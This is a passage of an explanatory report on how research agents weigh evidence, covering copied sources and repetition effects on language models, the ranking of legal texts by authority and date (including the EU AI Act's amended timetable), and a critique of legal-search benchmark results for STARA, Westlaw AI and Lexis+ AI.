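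If the directories are independent, their answer beats the register's 5.42 to 4.50 and has a 69% chance of being right, against 28% for the register's. If one directory copied the other, the copy adds no evidence, so the register's answer beats theirs 4.50 to 2.71 and has a 79% chance of being right, against 13% for theirs.

The agent often won't know whether one directory copied the other, so the method multiplies the second directory's vote by 1 − *cp*, where *p* is the probability of copying and *c* is the share of their answers that copiers copy. If *c* is 80%, the register wins once *p* is above about 42%. In this case, even without proof, a reasonable suspicion of copying is enough to change the answer.

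### What language models do with repetition

An agent that gives all the pages to a language model can't rely on the model to discount the copies. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on pairs of tables about fictional people, organisations and other things. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a woman's date of birth, and the model had to choose between the values. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the model's probabilities changed.

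All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

The researchers next set a government agency against social media users and varied how the users' answer appeared.

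| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference | Which source the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

The models responded much more to how often the text appeared than to how many people supported it. Telling them that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

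Schuster and colleagues propose training models to correct this. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers when one table appeared twice as the original model gave when each table appeared once. They also added a prompt about credibility. The training examples used newspapers and individuals, and the tests used government agencies and social media users. When a claim with no source was repeated against a government agency's claim, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. When the agency's claim was set against a social media user's, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

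The correction preserves the model's existing ranking of sources, even if that ranking is wrong. It has been shown to work on only one small model. The 13 models are no longer current, and they had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The repeated tables were exact copies, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software could have removed them.

Paraphrases can also persuade models. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models evidence against their first answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answers 6 to 12 percentage points more often than distinct documents did, although when an answer changed, it took slightly more paraphrases than distinct documents to change it. By contrast, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models partly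 discounted exact repetitions.

Telling a model that several reports share an origin has unpredictable effects. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, first in one report and then in three identical reports from different outlets. In a third version, they added a note that all three were reprints of one wire story. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

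| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The note barely changed the answers of the two smaller models, Llama and phi4. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted three reprints of one story less often than it accepted a single report (64% of the time), although the two should count equally. It also rejected every true claim about the invented people.

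A model can recognise that two sources share an origin and still count them as independent. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 a paper from a clinical trial of the migraine drug erenumab. When asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial, it chose correctly all ten times. When asked separately to combine the evidence, it counted a second paper from the first trial as independent confirmation all five times. The same happened with two other drug treatments. In two later cases, an instruction to group the papers by trial reduced this error from four times in five to none. The test is small, but it suggests that an agent should group its sources by origin before it weighs them.

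### Tracing a claim to its origin

Truth-discovery algorithms score sources but ignore the path by which a claim reached each one, as *Grading the Narrators* (2026) points out. For each important claim, an agent should record where every page got it. Several checks can help:

- Follow each link or citation back until it reaches a document that cites nothing earlier for the claim, and open that document.
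- Look for a news-agency credit, a press contact, or a note that two websites have the same owner.
- Compare the wording, especially quotations and unusual phrases.
- Compare publication dates and times. A page can't have copied from one that appeared later, and several similar pages within a few hours suggest a common source.
- Look for the same odd mistake, such as a misspelled name.

Suppose seven of the ten pages that give the company's headcount link to its press release. Two others link to nothing, but they appeared the same afternoon and misspell the chief executive's name the same way the release does. The tenth cites the annual report. The agent should group the first nine pages together, which leaves at most two independent sources. There may be only one, because the company wrote both the release and the annual report and could have taken the number from the same personnel database.

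The agent should count groups rather than pages, and show the model one page from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting claims into real news articles. Showing phi4 one article per group reduced its acceptance of false claims that had spread through reprints from 57% to 9%, and reduced its acceptance of true claims by only 2.4 percentage points. The 9% figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers had found those reprints with the same kind of text matching that they were testing. Llama 3.2 improved by a similar amount but accepted ten percentage points fewer true claims, because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too.

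When an agent groups pages that share a source, it should keep the useful details from each one. For example, a later paper from the same trial may report side effects that the first one left out. The agent should include those side effects but not count the paper as a second trial.

If the agent needs more evidence, it should look for another origin, such as a regulator's filing, rather than more pages. Discouraging agents from retracing their steps isn't enough. In *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), training made agents retrace their steps less often as they explored networks of linked evidence, but they also reached fewer distinct sources.

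### When pages hide their origin

These checks can fail when a page cites nothing and a language model has rewritten the text. Metales and colleagues' text-matching software found 92% of lightly edited reprints. They then had three models each rewrite 200 articles, and the software found none of the rewrites.

Names and numbers are harder to disguise in a rewrite. Metales and colleagues also measured what share of the names, dates, numbers and quotations in a later article was missing from an earlier one, and treated the later article as a copy if the share was below 40%. This test caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74% of rewrites when the model added invented details.

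It was much worse at recognising human rewriting. It flagged only 11 (17%) of 63 pairs of articles that drew on the same source. A journalist who rewrites a press release usually adds names and figures from elsewhere, so the article looks new even if the disputed claim comes directly from the release. The test also can't distinguish an article that repeats a claim from one that denies it, because both may contain the same names.

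A few missed copies can undo the benefit of grouping. If software catches each of ten copies 92% of the time, independently, it has a 57% chance of missing at least one. A rule that accepts any claim with two apparent sources would then accept the copied claim more than half the time. In the rewriting tests, the misses were concentrated in a few articles, so the actual risk was lower than 57%.

When the agent can't establish where a page got its claim, it should give a range for the number of independent sources. If two pages have known, separate origins and three others cite nothing, there are between two and five independent sources. If the answer depends on which number is right, the agent should treat the question as unresolved. The agent shouldn't assume that a page is independent just because there is no sign of copying.

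### When repetition adds evidence

One objection to grouping is that repetition can be informative. If several editors each checked the company's staff numbers before publishing them, their agreement is stronger evidence than a single press release. Dong and colleagues note that copiers may verify what they copy, so their method reduces a copier's vote instead of always removing it.

How much the extra reports are worth depends on how closely their errors are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If *k* estimates are equally precise and the correlation between their errors is ρ, together they are worth

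*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Ten estimates are worth ten if their errors are unrelated and one if they are exact copies. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 1.8, and adding more estimates can never bring the total above two.

Shao and colleagues also calculated this for yes-or-no questions, using three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. The three were equivalent to 3.0 independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1.0 when they were copies. An instruction to count each source once therefore discards evidence unless the reports are copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed such an instruction almost exactly in all 744 cases where the errors were unrelated, and their probability estimates became less accurate as a result. Claude Haiku 5.5 also became less accurate in those cases, but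 more accurate when the reports were copies.

An editor who checks a number in a press release and finds it correct may publish the same sentence as one who pasted it without checking. An agent should give a page extra weight when the page describes its own check, for example by naming a document or witness that the press release doesn't mention. This rule will undervalue some careful editors, but that is usually safer than giving every copy full weight, which can make the agent confident of a false answer. Undervaluing a page leaves the agent less certain than it could be, which gives it a reason to keep searching.

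The kind of check also matters. An editor who phones the company's press office may catch a misprint in the announcement, but if the company has the number wrong, the press office will probably repeat the error. Comparing the number with payroll tax filings is more likely to catch either mistake.

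## Ranking legal sources by their authority

On a question of law, one controlling text outweighs any number of independent guides. An agent looking for that text may find several that address the same conduct, such as a constitution, a statute, a regulation issued under the statute, and older versions of all three. To choose among them, it needs to know each text's rank, dates and scope.

### Three rules for conflicting laws

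*ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists lawyers' three traditional rules for choosing between conflicting legal texts: a higher law prevails over a lower one, a specific law over a general one, and a later law over an earlier one.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause as an example of a higher source prevailing over a lower one. The clause puts federal law above state law, but only where the two conflict. If federal law sets a minimum wage and a state sets a higher one, an employer can obey both by paying the state's rate. An agent that reported the federal rate because federal law ranks higher would lead the employer to break state law.

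Treaties and federal statutes have equal rank in the United States, so the later one prevails. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), importers of Dominican sugar argued that a treaty entitled them to the same exemption from duty as Hawaiian sugar. A later statute imposed the duty, and the Supreme Court held that the statute controlled.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has an example of a specific rule overriding a general one. It generally allows a company to process personal data if the person consents. For online services offered to children, however, a separate article requires a parent's authorisation if the child is below an age that each member state sets between 13 and 16. Li and colleagues give the example of a child under 13 who accepts ChatGPT's terms. An agent that read only the general rule would treat this consent as valid.

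An agent should compare rank first, because a lower law can't override a higher one just by being newer or more detailed. Between laws of equal rank, the rules favoring the newer law and the more specific law can conflict. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), a 1934 statute gave qualified Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and a 1972 statute banned racial discrimination in federal employment. The preference was older but more specific. A lower court held that the ban had repealed the preference, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It reasoned that a general statute doesn't cancel an earlier specific one unless Congress clearly intended it to, and noted that Congress had passed two new preferences for Native Americans within months of the ban.

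In *Morton v. Mancari*, the Supreme Court held that an earlier, specific statute survived a later, general one, so an agent that ranked federal statutes only by date would have got the case wrong. But the specific law doesn't always prevail, because a legislature can make clear that a new general rule replaces every earlier exception. If no court has decided the point, the agent should report that the rules conflict and give the arguments for each reading.

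### The text people read and the text that controls

Most people look up US federal law in the United States Code, which arranges it by subject into numbered titles. Congress's statutes first appear in the *Statutes at Large*, in the order Congress passed them. Under section 204 of the Code's *Title 1—General Provisions*, a title's authority depends on whether Congress has enacted the whole title as law. If it has, the title's text is "legal evidence" of the law. Otherwise the text is only prima facie evidence, which courts accept until someone shows that the underlying statute differs.

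Congress has enacted 27 titles of the United States Code as law, including those on crime and bankruptcy. The official list of these titles doesn't include Title 12, on banking, or Title 26, on tax, but according to a note, Title 26's sections are identical to those of the Internal Revenue Code, which Congress enacted separately. An agent that quotes the United States Code should therefore check whether Congress has enacted the title and, if not, compare the passage with the statute.

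*U.S. National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993) shows how much this can matter. A 1916 statute allowed national banks to sell insurance from towns of no more than 5,000 people. In 1952 the Code's editors dropped the provision, with a note that Congress had repealed it in 1918. Decades later, a regulator allowed the Oregon bank to sell insurance nationwide from its branch in the small town of Banks, and insurance agents' associations sued. They didn't argue that the provision had been repealed, but the court of appeals raised the question itself and held that it had been.

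The answer depended on quotation marks in the 1916 statute, which amended several older laws and used the marks to show which new text belonged to which law. Read literally, the marks put the insurance provision in a section that Congress rewrote in 1918, leaving the provision out. The Supreme Court concluded from the statute's structure, language and subject matter that the marks were misplaced. The provision belonged to a section of the Federal Reserve Act that the 1918 statute didn't change, so it was still law.

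An agent that searched only the Code would have reported that banks had no such power. If it had also checked the *Statutes at Large*, it would have had good reason to doubt this, because Congress had amended the supposedly repealed provision in 1982. The agent could have reported the conflict between the Code and the statutes, but only a court could settle what the misplaced quotation marks meant.

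The European Union has a similar division. Its law website, EUR-Lex, publishes consolidated texts, which merge an act with its later amendments and are much easier to read than the separate documents. The European Union's *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689* (2024), the French consolidated text of the AI Act, states in its header that it is only a documentation tool and has no legal effect. The authentic versions are in the *Official Journal*. An agent can use the consolidated text to find a rule, but it should confirm the wording in the *Official Journal* and cite that.

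Even the *Official Journal* can contain conflicting wordings, because it publishes most EU legislation in 24 languages and all the versions are equally authentic. *Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969) concerned a scheme that sold cheap butter to people on welfare. The German version required a coupon with the recipient's name on it, while the French version required only an individualised coupon. The Court of Justice compared the versions, considered the scheme's purpose and held that the coupon did not have to show the name.

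An agent that read only the German text would have reported a requirement that didn't exist, even though its source was official, current and authentic. If an answer depends on one word of EU law, the agent should compare several language versions and report any difference. It can't resolve the difference by counting how many versions support each reading, because the meaning also depends on the law's purpose.

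### When the AI Act's high-risk duties begin

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as risk management and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as screening job applicants. It can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Suppose a company asks an agent in December 2026 when these requirements begin to apply. The agent could find four different dates, most of them on official websites.

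The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the start dates in the original 2024 AI Act. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page reproduces the original dates. *Regulation 2024/1689/EU* (2024), a web page from the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, predates the amendment. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* reflects the amendment, but an older copy of that page doesn't.

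| Where the agent looks | Date it finds | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|
| EU-OSHA page | 2 August 2026 | The Act in general |
| Mishcon de Reya page | 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 | Annex III and Annex I systems, before the amendment |
| European Commission timeline, older copy | 2 August 2027 | The last stage of the original timetable |
| Amending regulation, first recital | 2 August 2027 | The last stage of the original timetable |
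| European Commission timeline, current opening sentence | 2 August 2028 | The last main stage of the new timetable |
| Amending regulation, Article 1(40) | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Annex III and Annex I systems, now |

Article 1(40) gives the current answer: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

The first recital of the same regulation also gives an outdated date. It describes the whole Act as applying by 2 August 2027, the timetable that the regulation changed. Recitals explain why the legislature acted and can't override the numbered articles. An agent that identified the controlling document but quoted the first date in it would therefore give the wrong answer.

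EU-OSHA's date is still correct as the Act's general start date, which the amendment didn't change. But even in 2024 the page was an incomplete guide to high-risk systems, because it didn't mention the later date for Annex I. A short excerpt from the current law could mislead an agent in the same way. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which copies the consolidated text, shows that Article 113 still gives 2 August 2026 and then lists exceptions after the word "However". An excerpt that ended before the exceptions would give the wrong date for every high-risk system.

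Some of these mistakes are more serious than others. A company that relied on an outdated page would waste money by preparing too early. A company with an Annex III system would be eight months late if it used the 2 August 2028 date at the opening of the Commission's current timeline as its deadline.

The agent also needs to check whether the system is already on sale. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant start date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's recitals, a system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of that type and model went on sale. A company that first sells its job-screening system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design after 2 December without meeting the new requirements, while a competitor that starts selling in January 2028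 must meet them at once. If a system is meant for use by public authorities, its provider and the authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

Machinery is a separate case because the amendment moved the EU's machinery law to another part of Annex I, so most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to machines directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. An agent that gave the Annex I date for an industrial robot would have the correct date but might refer the manufacturer to the Act instead of the machinery law.

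### Finding the version in force on a given date

To find out what an EU act provided on a particular date, an agent can rebuild the text:

1. Start with the act as it first appeared in the *Official Journal*.
2. List every later act that amends or corrects it.
3. Work out when each of these entered into force and when each changed provision starts to apply.
4. Make the changes that were in force on the date in question, in order.
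5. Compare the result with the consolidated text for that date. The date is part of the consolidated text's number, so 02024R1689-20260727 is the AI Act as of 27 July 2026.

For the AI Act amendment, the third step requires counting days. The *Official Journal* published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force "on the third day following" publication, which was 27 July. An agent that counted the 24th as the first day would get 26 July, a day early. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page states the date, so an agent can check its result there.

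Before 27 July, the answer to the company's question was different.

| Date of the question | Status of the amendment | Start date for Annex III systems under the law in force |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2026 | Signed but not published | 2 August 2026 |
| 25 July 2026 | Published but not in force | 2 August 2026 |
| 27 July 2026 | In force | 2 December 2027 |

On 20 July, the agent should have given 2 August 2026 as the date in force and added that the EU had adopted a postponement to 2 December 2027 but not yet published it. Reporting only the earlier date would have been legally correct but would have misled the company, which was about to get another 16 months, while reporting only the later one would have treated an amendment as law too soon. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) usefully shows the old date for Annex I systems next to the new one, so a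 reader who has seen both can tell that one replaced the other.

The agent should also distinguish entry into force from application. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, when it became part of EU law, but most of its duties started to apply later. Official pages don't always make this distinction. The older Commission timeline described most of the Act's rules as coming into force on 2 August 2026, although they had already done so two years earlier.

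An agent often needs the law that was in force when the conduct occurred, rather than when the question was asked. For a 2030 dispute over a system first sold in January 2028, that means the law as of January 2028, plus any later changes that apply retroactively.

### Building rank and dates into a search system

Standard RAG systems retrieve passages that are similar in meaning to the question. This is a poor way to choose between two versions of a law. The old and new versions of Article 113, for example, cover the same subject in nearly the same words. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) therefore proposes that a legal search system look up the version by fixed rules and leave the language model to interpret the question and write the answer.

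In such a system, the database stores every version of a provision with the dates it was in force. For Article 113, it would hold one version that ran from 1 August 2024 to 26 July 2026 and another that started on 27 July 2026. A query for 1 July 2026 could return only the older one. Each version would also have a status, such as suspended or repealed, and a link to the act that changed it.

The database should also record when it received each version. Suppose it didn't load the AI Act amendment until 3 August. A report written on 30 July would give the old dates. An auditor could see from the recorded date that the agent had reported its data correctly but the data was out of date.

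A provision's legal effect also depends on its place in the document. De Martim gives the example of a phrase in the Brazilian constitution that translates as "religious entities and temples of any cult". The phrase has no legal effect on its own. The opening words of the article show that it is part of a list of things that governments may not tax, but a system that splits documents into short passages might store those words separately.

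De Martim reports no tests of this design. It should work well for express amendments, which state exactly what they change and when. It is less reliable when one law may have repealed another without saying so, and de Martim recommends that the system flag such cases for a person to interpret. But the system can flag a case only if someone has noticed the doubt. The editors of the US Code thought Congress had repealed the bank insurance provision, and a database built from their notes would have returned the wrong status without flagging any doubt.

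A search system also has to follow references from one law to another. South Korea's fire-safety rules have four levels: an act, an enforcement decree, an enforcement rule and a technical standard. The act sets general principles and leaves exact measurements to the lower levels. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested search methods on 876 questions people had asked the country's fire agency. One person asked whether to include an open corridor in the floor area when deciding if a floor counts as "windowless", which can determine whether it needs sprinklers. The fire-safety decree defines a windowless floor but refers to a building decree for how to measure floor area, so an agent needs the building decree too to answer the question.

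Chae and colleagues wrote a program that follows the citations in the first search results and moves the cited provisions up the ranking. The table shows the share of relevant provisions that appeared in the first ten results.

| Search method | Without following citations | Following citations |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 23.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-Emb-0.6B | 48.7% | 53.3% |
| BGE-M3 | 53.8% | 54.7% |

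The gain was under five percentage points for one search model and under one for the other. The average question needed only 1.5 provisions, so many questions may have had no citation to follow. Even the best method missed about 45% of the relevant provisions in the first ten results and 25% in the first fifty. For compliance work, an agent should open every provision that its main source cites on the point in question rather than rely on the ranking to find them.

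The researchers also had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions that needed two linked provisions, and kept 3,395 after checks. They used these to test whether models would decline to answer when one provision was missing. Models with extra training in the field were more likely to make up an answer. This training may have taught them enough about the rules to guess.

The Korean benchmark uses only texts in force on 30 April 2025, so it doesn't test whether an agent can avoid outdated law. The researchers set this limit because commercial search engines often still ranked pages on the old fire-safety code first, even though a 2022 reform had replaced it. Those pages ranked highly because people had clicked on them for years.

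*LawCompass* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Chinese law that orders its sources by authority. The system searches 220,000 statutory provisions and 100,000 court cases, then sorts the statutes by legal rank and the cases by their weight as references. It also instructs the language model to present and cite the higher-ranking sources first.

Two people with legal training judged the first five passages the system returned for each of 20 queries. They rated 79% as relevant when the system reworded the query, compared with 76% when it searched only with the user's own words. Cheng and colleagues did not test the system without the rank ordering, so there is no evidence yet that the ordering improves its answers.

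Ranking sources by authority may not be enough. The paper's sample report cites two web pages for its claim that Chinese law caps the compensation highly paid employees can receive on dismissal, although the cap is in the Labor Contract Law. A stricter system could refuse to accept web pages as the only sources for a legal rule.

If an agent sorts sources by rank and reads only the first few, it can miss the answer. In the Korean system, the exact measurement is often in a technical standard, which ranks lowest. The agent should start with the act, follow its references down to the standard, and use rank only if the two conflict.

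### What rank cannot decide

Ranking legal provisions correctly doesn't make up for missing facts. *ContextLens* applies a fixed order of priority within a single regulation: whether the regulation covers the situation, then special conditions, then ordinary provisions, then general principles. This order would correctly put the rule on children's consent above the general rule on consent, but only if the system knew the user's age. When Li and colleagues tested the system on 1,228 cases under the GDPR and the AI Act, nearly all the cases lacked some fact that might have changed the result. The system lists these missing facts, which is more useful to a compliance officer than a verdict alone.

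It can also be hard to tell whether a source is official. Li and colleagues based their AI Act questions on what they call the "official" compliance checker, but it is on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The checker has no legal authority, though it may well be accurate.

A lower-ranking law can limit a higher one when the higher law allows it. The amended AI Act requires the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that specify where the Act's requirements can be relaxed because product laws already give equivalent protection. These rules will rank below the Act, so an agent that always preferred the higher-ranking text would tell some manufacturers to follow requirements that no longer applied to them.

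Even when the agent has the right text, its meaning may be in dispute. Courts can change how a provision applies without changing its wording, so the agent has to look for decisions that interpret the provision as well as for amendments. He et al. found that language models agreed more often on whether conduct broke a rule when they were instructed to follow a particular method of interpretation. The rules in that study were principles for AI behaviour, not statutes, and models can agree on a wrong reading.

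Sometimes none of the three rules gives an answer. If a legislature adopts two contradictory provisions in the same act, they have the same rank and date, and they may be equally specific. He et al. cite an American principle of interpretation under which neither provision has any effect. An agent shouldn't announce on its own that neither has effect, because a court would first look for a reading that allowed both to stand.

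The rules also apply only within a single legal system. A company that sells the same product in the EU and California may face different requirements in each, and neither set outranks the other. The agent should report both sets and check whether one version of the product could satisfy both.

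## Checking summaries of the law against the law

An agent that looks up a legal rule will usually find a summary of it before it finds the law itself. To find out which states pay unemployment benefits to people looking only for part-time work, an agent would have to read 50 state codes if it didn't use a statutory survey, which compiles every legal provision on one question, often across many jurisdictions. A survey is a reporting source, so it can be wrong even when government lawyers have spent months on it.

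The US Department of Labor publishes a survey of state unemployment insurance laws. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) reports that about six lawyers spend roughly six months producing the survey's 200 pages of tables, which compare the states on 101 points. The department doesn't release citations to the provisions behind the tables. Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 edition into LaborBench, a set of questions for testing AI systems, and used the lawyers' tables as the answer key.

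*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. STARA (Statutory Research Assistant) is a research system from Stanford University, while Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI are the state-survey features of commercial legal databases. STARA did best. The researchers checked its apparent mistakes against the statutes and concluded that in 135 cases STARA was right and the Labor Department's lawyers had missed a provision.

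### How STARA reads a legal code

Like the phrase from the Brazilian constitution, many passages in statutes make no sense on their own. *What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, gives the example of a paragraph, not even a complete sentence, about cost savings from transferring agencies to "the Corporation". The opening words of its list show that it is one item in a reorganisation plan the President had to send to Congress, and a definition elsewhere identifies the Corporation as a federal development bank. A standard RAG system returned the paragraph with its immediate neighbours, which explained neither point.

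STARA works in five steps:

1. It splits a code into its smallest numbered units, records where each one sits, and then joins or divides them into pieces of about 1,000 words.
2. It attaches to each piece the headings above it, the definitions of terms it uses, the opening words of any list it belongs to, and any later wording that qualifies it.
3. A language model turns the user's question into detailed criteria.
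4. A keyword filter selects every provision that might be relevant, often several thousand.
5. A language model reads each selected provision with its attachments, decides whether it meets the criteria, and gives its reasons.

The fifth step differs most from standard RAG because STARA evaluates every provision that passes the filter, whereas the RAG systems that Hariri and Ho tested used only the top five results.

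STARA identified legal provisions much more accurately when it was also given related text attached to them. When Surani and colleagues used it to list federal crimes, a basic version without this text was right about 58% of the provisions it flagged. Better instructions raised this to 76%, and adding the opening words of lists and the later qualifications raised it to 96%. Headings, definitions and cross-references did not raise it further. They did raise the share of provisions for which STARA also extracted the offence and penalty correctly, from 70% to 76%, but the researchers checked only 50 provisions per version, so the difference is three provisions.

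The full system found 1,983 sections of federal law that create crimes, 514 more than the most thorough previous count. On the same task, Google's Gemini Deep Research found 282 and OpenAI's deep research agent found 84, each in its best of three runs. Both products were early versions, but an agent that searches the web and reads a selection of pages is poorly suited to finding every provision of a given kind.

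### The scores and the 135 omissions

The table gives the results on unemployment insurance. Precision is the share of a tool's yes answers that were right, and recall is the share of the true yes answers that it found.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 64% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 41% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
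| STARA, after correcting the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% | 91% |

Westlaw AI said yes far too often, with 596 false positives, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions it should have found. Both were less accurate than the best standard RAG system in Hariri and Ho's earlier test, which used a small model from 2024 and got 71.6% of the yes-or-no questions right. (The 2026 paper puts the best earlier system at 66%, but that number matches the earlier paper's average. STARA's lead over standard RAG is therefore about 11 points, not 17.)

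The paper also reports two F1 scores for a baseline that answers yes to everything, 73% in its introduction and 67% in its results table. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table lists the baseline's precision as 50% and its recall as 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 67%.

But even 67% seems to be the wrong baseline for the commercial tools. Westlaw AI's precision was 50%, so it gave one false yes for every correct one. If a share *p* of the answers in the original key were yes, it found 0.91*p*, missed 0.09*p*, and gave about 0.91*p* false yeses, so its errors add up to *p*. It was wrong on 42% of questions, so about 42% of the answers were yes, and the other tools' scores imply nearly the same share. On that key, always answering yes would have an F1 of 59%, below Westlaw AI's 64%, and always answering no would be right 58% of the time, the same as Westlaw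 AI. Adding the 135 omissions raises the share of yes answers to about half, so the researchers probably calculated the baseline from the corrected key and the commercial tools' scores from the original one.

Afane and colleagues reviewed all 181 questions on which STARA's answer was yes and the key's was no. They judged that STARA had found a real provision in 135, misread the law in 44, and cited another state's law in two. The largest group of omissions concerned when a state lets people keep benefits it overpaid them. For California, the Labor Department listed only financial hardship as a reason. The state's code also excuses a person who was not at fault if recovery would be "against equity and good conscience", and a person whose employer induced or coerced the overpayment.

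Michigan had nine omissions in 31 questions, while Arizona and Kentucky had none. States use different words for the same idea and sometimes put the relevant rule in a definition or a cross-reference, where a keyword search or a lawyer can miss it.

Other official lists have similar gaps. The Clerk of the House of Representatives publishes a list of the reports that federal bodies must send to Congress. The list covers 1,449 sections of the US Code, but STARA found reporting requirements in 6,814. Surani and colleagues estimate from a sample of 50 that 96% of STARA's findings were correct.

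### West Virginia and Michigan

One LaborBench question asks whether a state can recover excess food stamps by deducting the debt from a person's unemployment benefits. The Labor Department's survey didn't list West Virginia as a state that can. STARA answered yes and cited section 21A-6-17 of the state's code.

The West Virginia Legislature's *Food stamp overissuance intercept of unemployment benefits*, the official text, requires the state's unemployment commissioner to "deduct and withhold" the debt from any unemployment compensation payable to the person who owes it. Justia's copy of the code, *Food stamp overissuance intercept of unemployment benefits* (2005), also contains the section, so it was already in the code 18 years before the lawyers compiled the 2023 survey.

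A reader who stopped at that sentence could still overstate the rule. FindLaw's *West Virginia Code § 21A-6-17* includes subsection (e), under which the section applies only if the welfare department has arranged to reimburse the commissioner's administrative costs. The statute shows that West Virginia has the authority to make deductions, which answers the question, but not that anyone's benefits are being reduced. An agent advising a claimant would need to find out whether the two agencies have made that arrangement.

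STARA's answer for Michigan was also yes, but it was wrong. The section it cited lets the state share information with the US Department of Agriculture for the food stamp programme, but doesn't let it deduct anything. The two kinds of provision are easy to confuse because they mention the same agencies and benefits. West Virginia has both. Justia's *Disclosure of information to food stamp agencies* (2018) reproduces a separate section that requires the state to tell food stamp agencies, on request, what benefits a person receives. To tell these sections apart, an agent has to check whether the verb requires an official to disclose or to deduct.

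Westlaw AI made this kind of mistake much more often. It gave 21 apparent false positives on the question, and only one turned out to be right. For Alaska it cited four provisions, on child support, arrangements with other states, overpaid unemployment benefits, and the food stamp programme's own debt collection. None authorises the deduction, so the four citations gave the reader more to check than STARA's single one for West Virginia without providing stronger support.

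A correct answer can also have a bad citation. Afane and colleagues count all three of Lexis+ AI's yes answers to this question as correct. But its New Hampshire entry cites a section on self-employment assistance, with a note that the section doesn't explicitly address food stamp debts.

### How far to trust the 92%

The people who judged the disputed answers had an interest in the result, because developers of STARA co-wrote the study. The paper describes no outside or blind review of the 135 corrections. But STARA cites a provision for each correction, so anyone can check them, and the West Virginia one holds up.

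Some of the other corrections depend on how one reads the question. The researchers counted Minnesota as having a self-employment assistance programme because it runs a scheme under another name that they considered equivalent. They also counted a Missouri provision, although parts of it depend on a 2009 federal stimulus law. If a stricter reviewer rejected one in five of the corrections, STARA's accuracy would fall by less than two points, to about 90%.

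A few omissions may also be due to how the benchmark was made. Hariri and Ho made many of the questions from tables, marking the states listed in a table as yes and all the others as no, and they typically asked whether a state had express statutory language on the subject. If the lawyers meant a table to show what states do in practice, they could have been right to leave out a state that had a power but didn't use it.

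The researchers corrected the answer key only for STARA, since Westlaw AI's 596 false positives were too many to review. Comparing STARA's 92% with the other tools' original scores is therefore unfair, but the correction can't explain STARA's lead. On the original key, STARA was already 19 points ahead of Lexis+ AI. If Westlaw AI had answered yes to all 135 of the corrected questions, its accuracy would have risen only to about 66%. Lexis+ AI had 97 false positives, so it could have been right on at most 97 of the 135, for an accuracy of about 68%.

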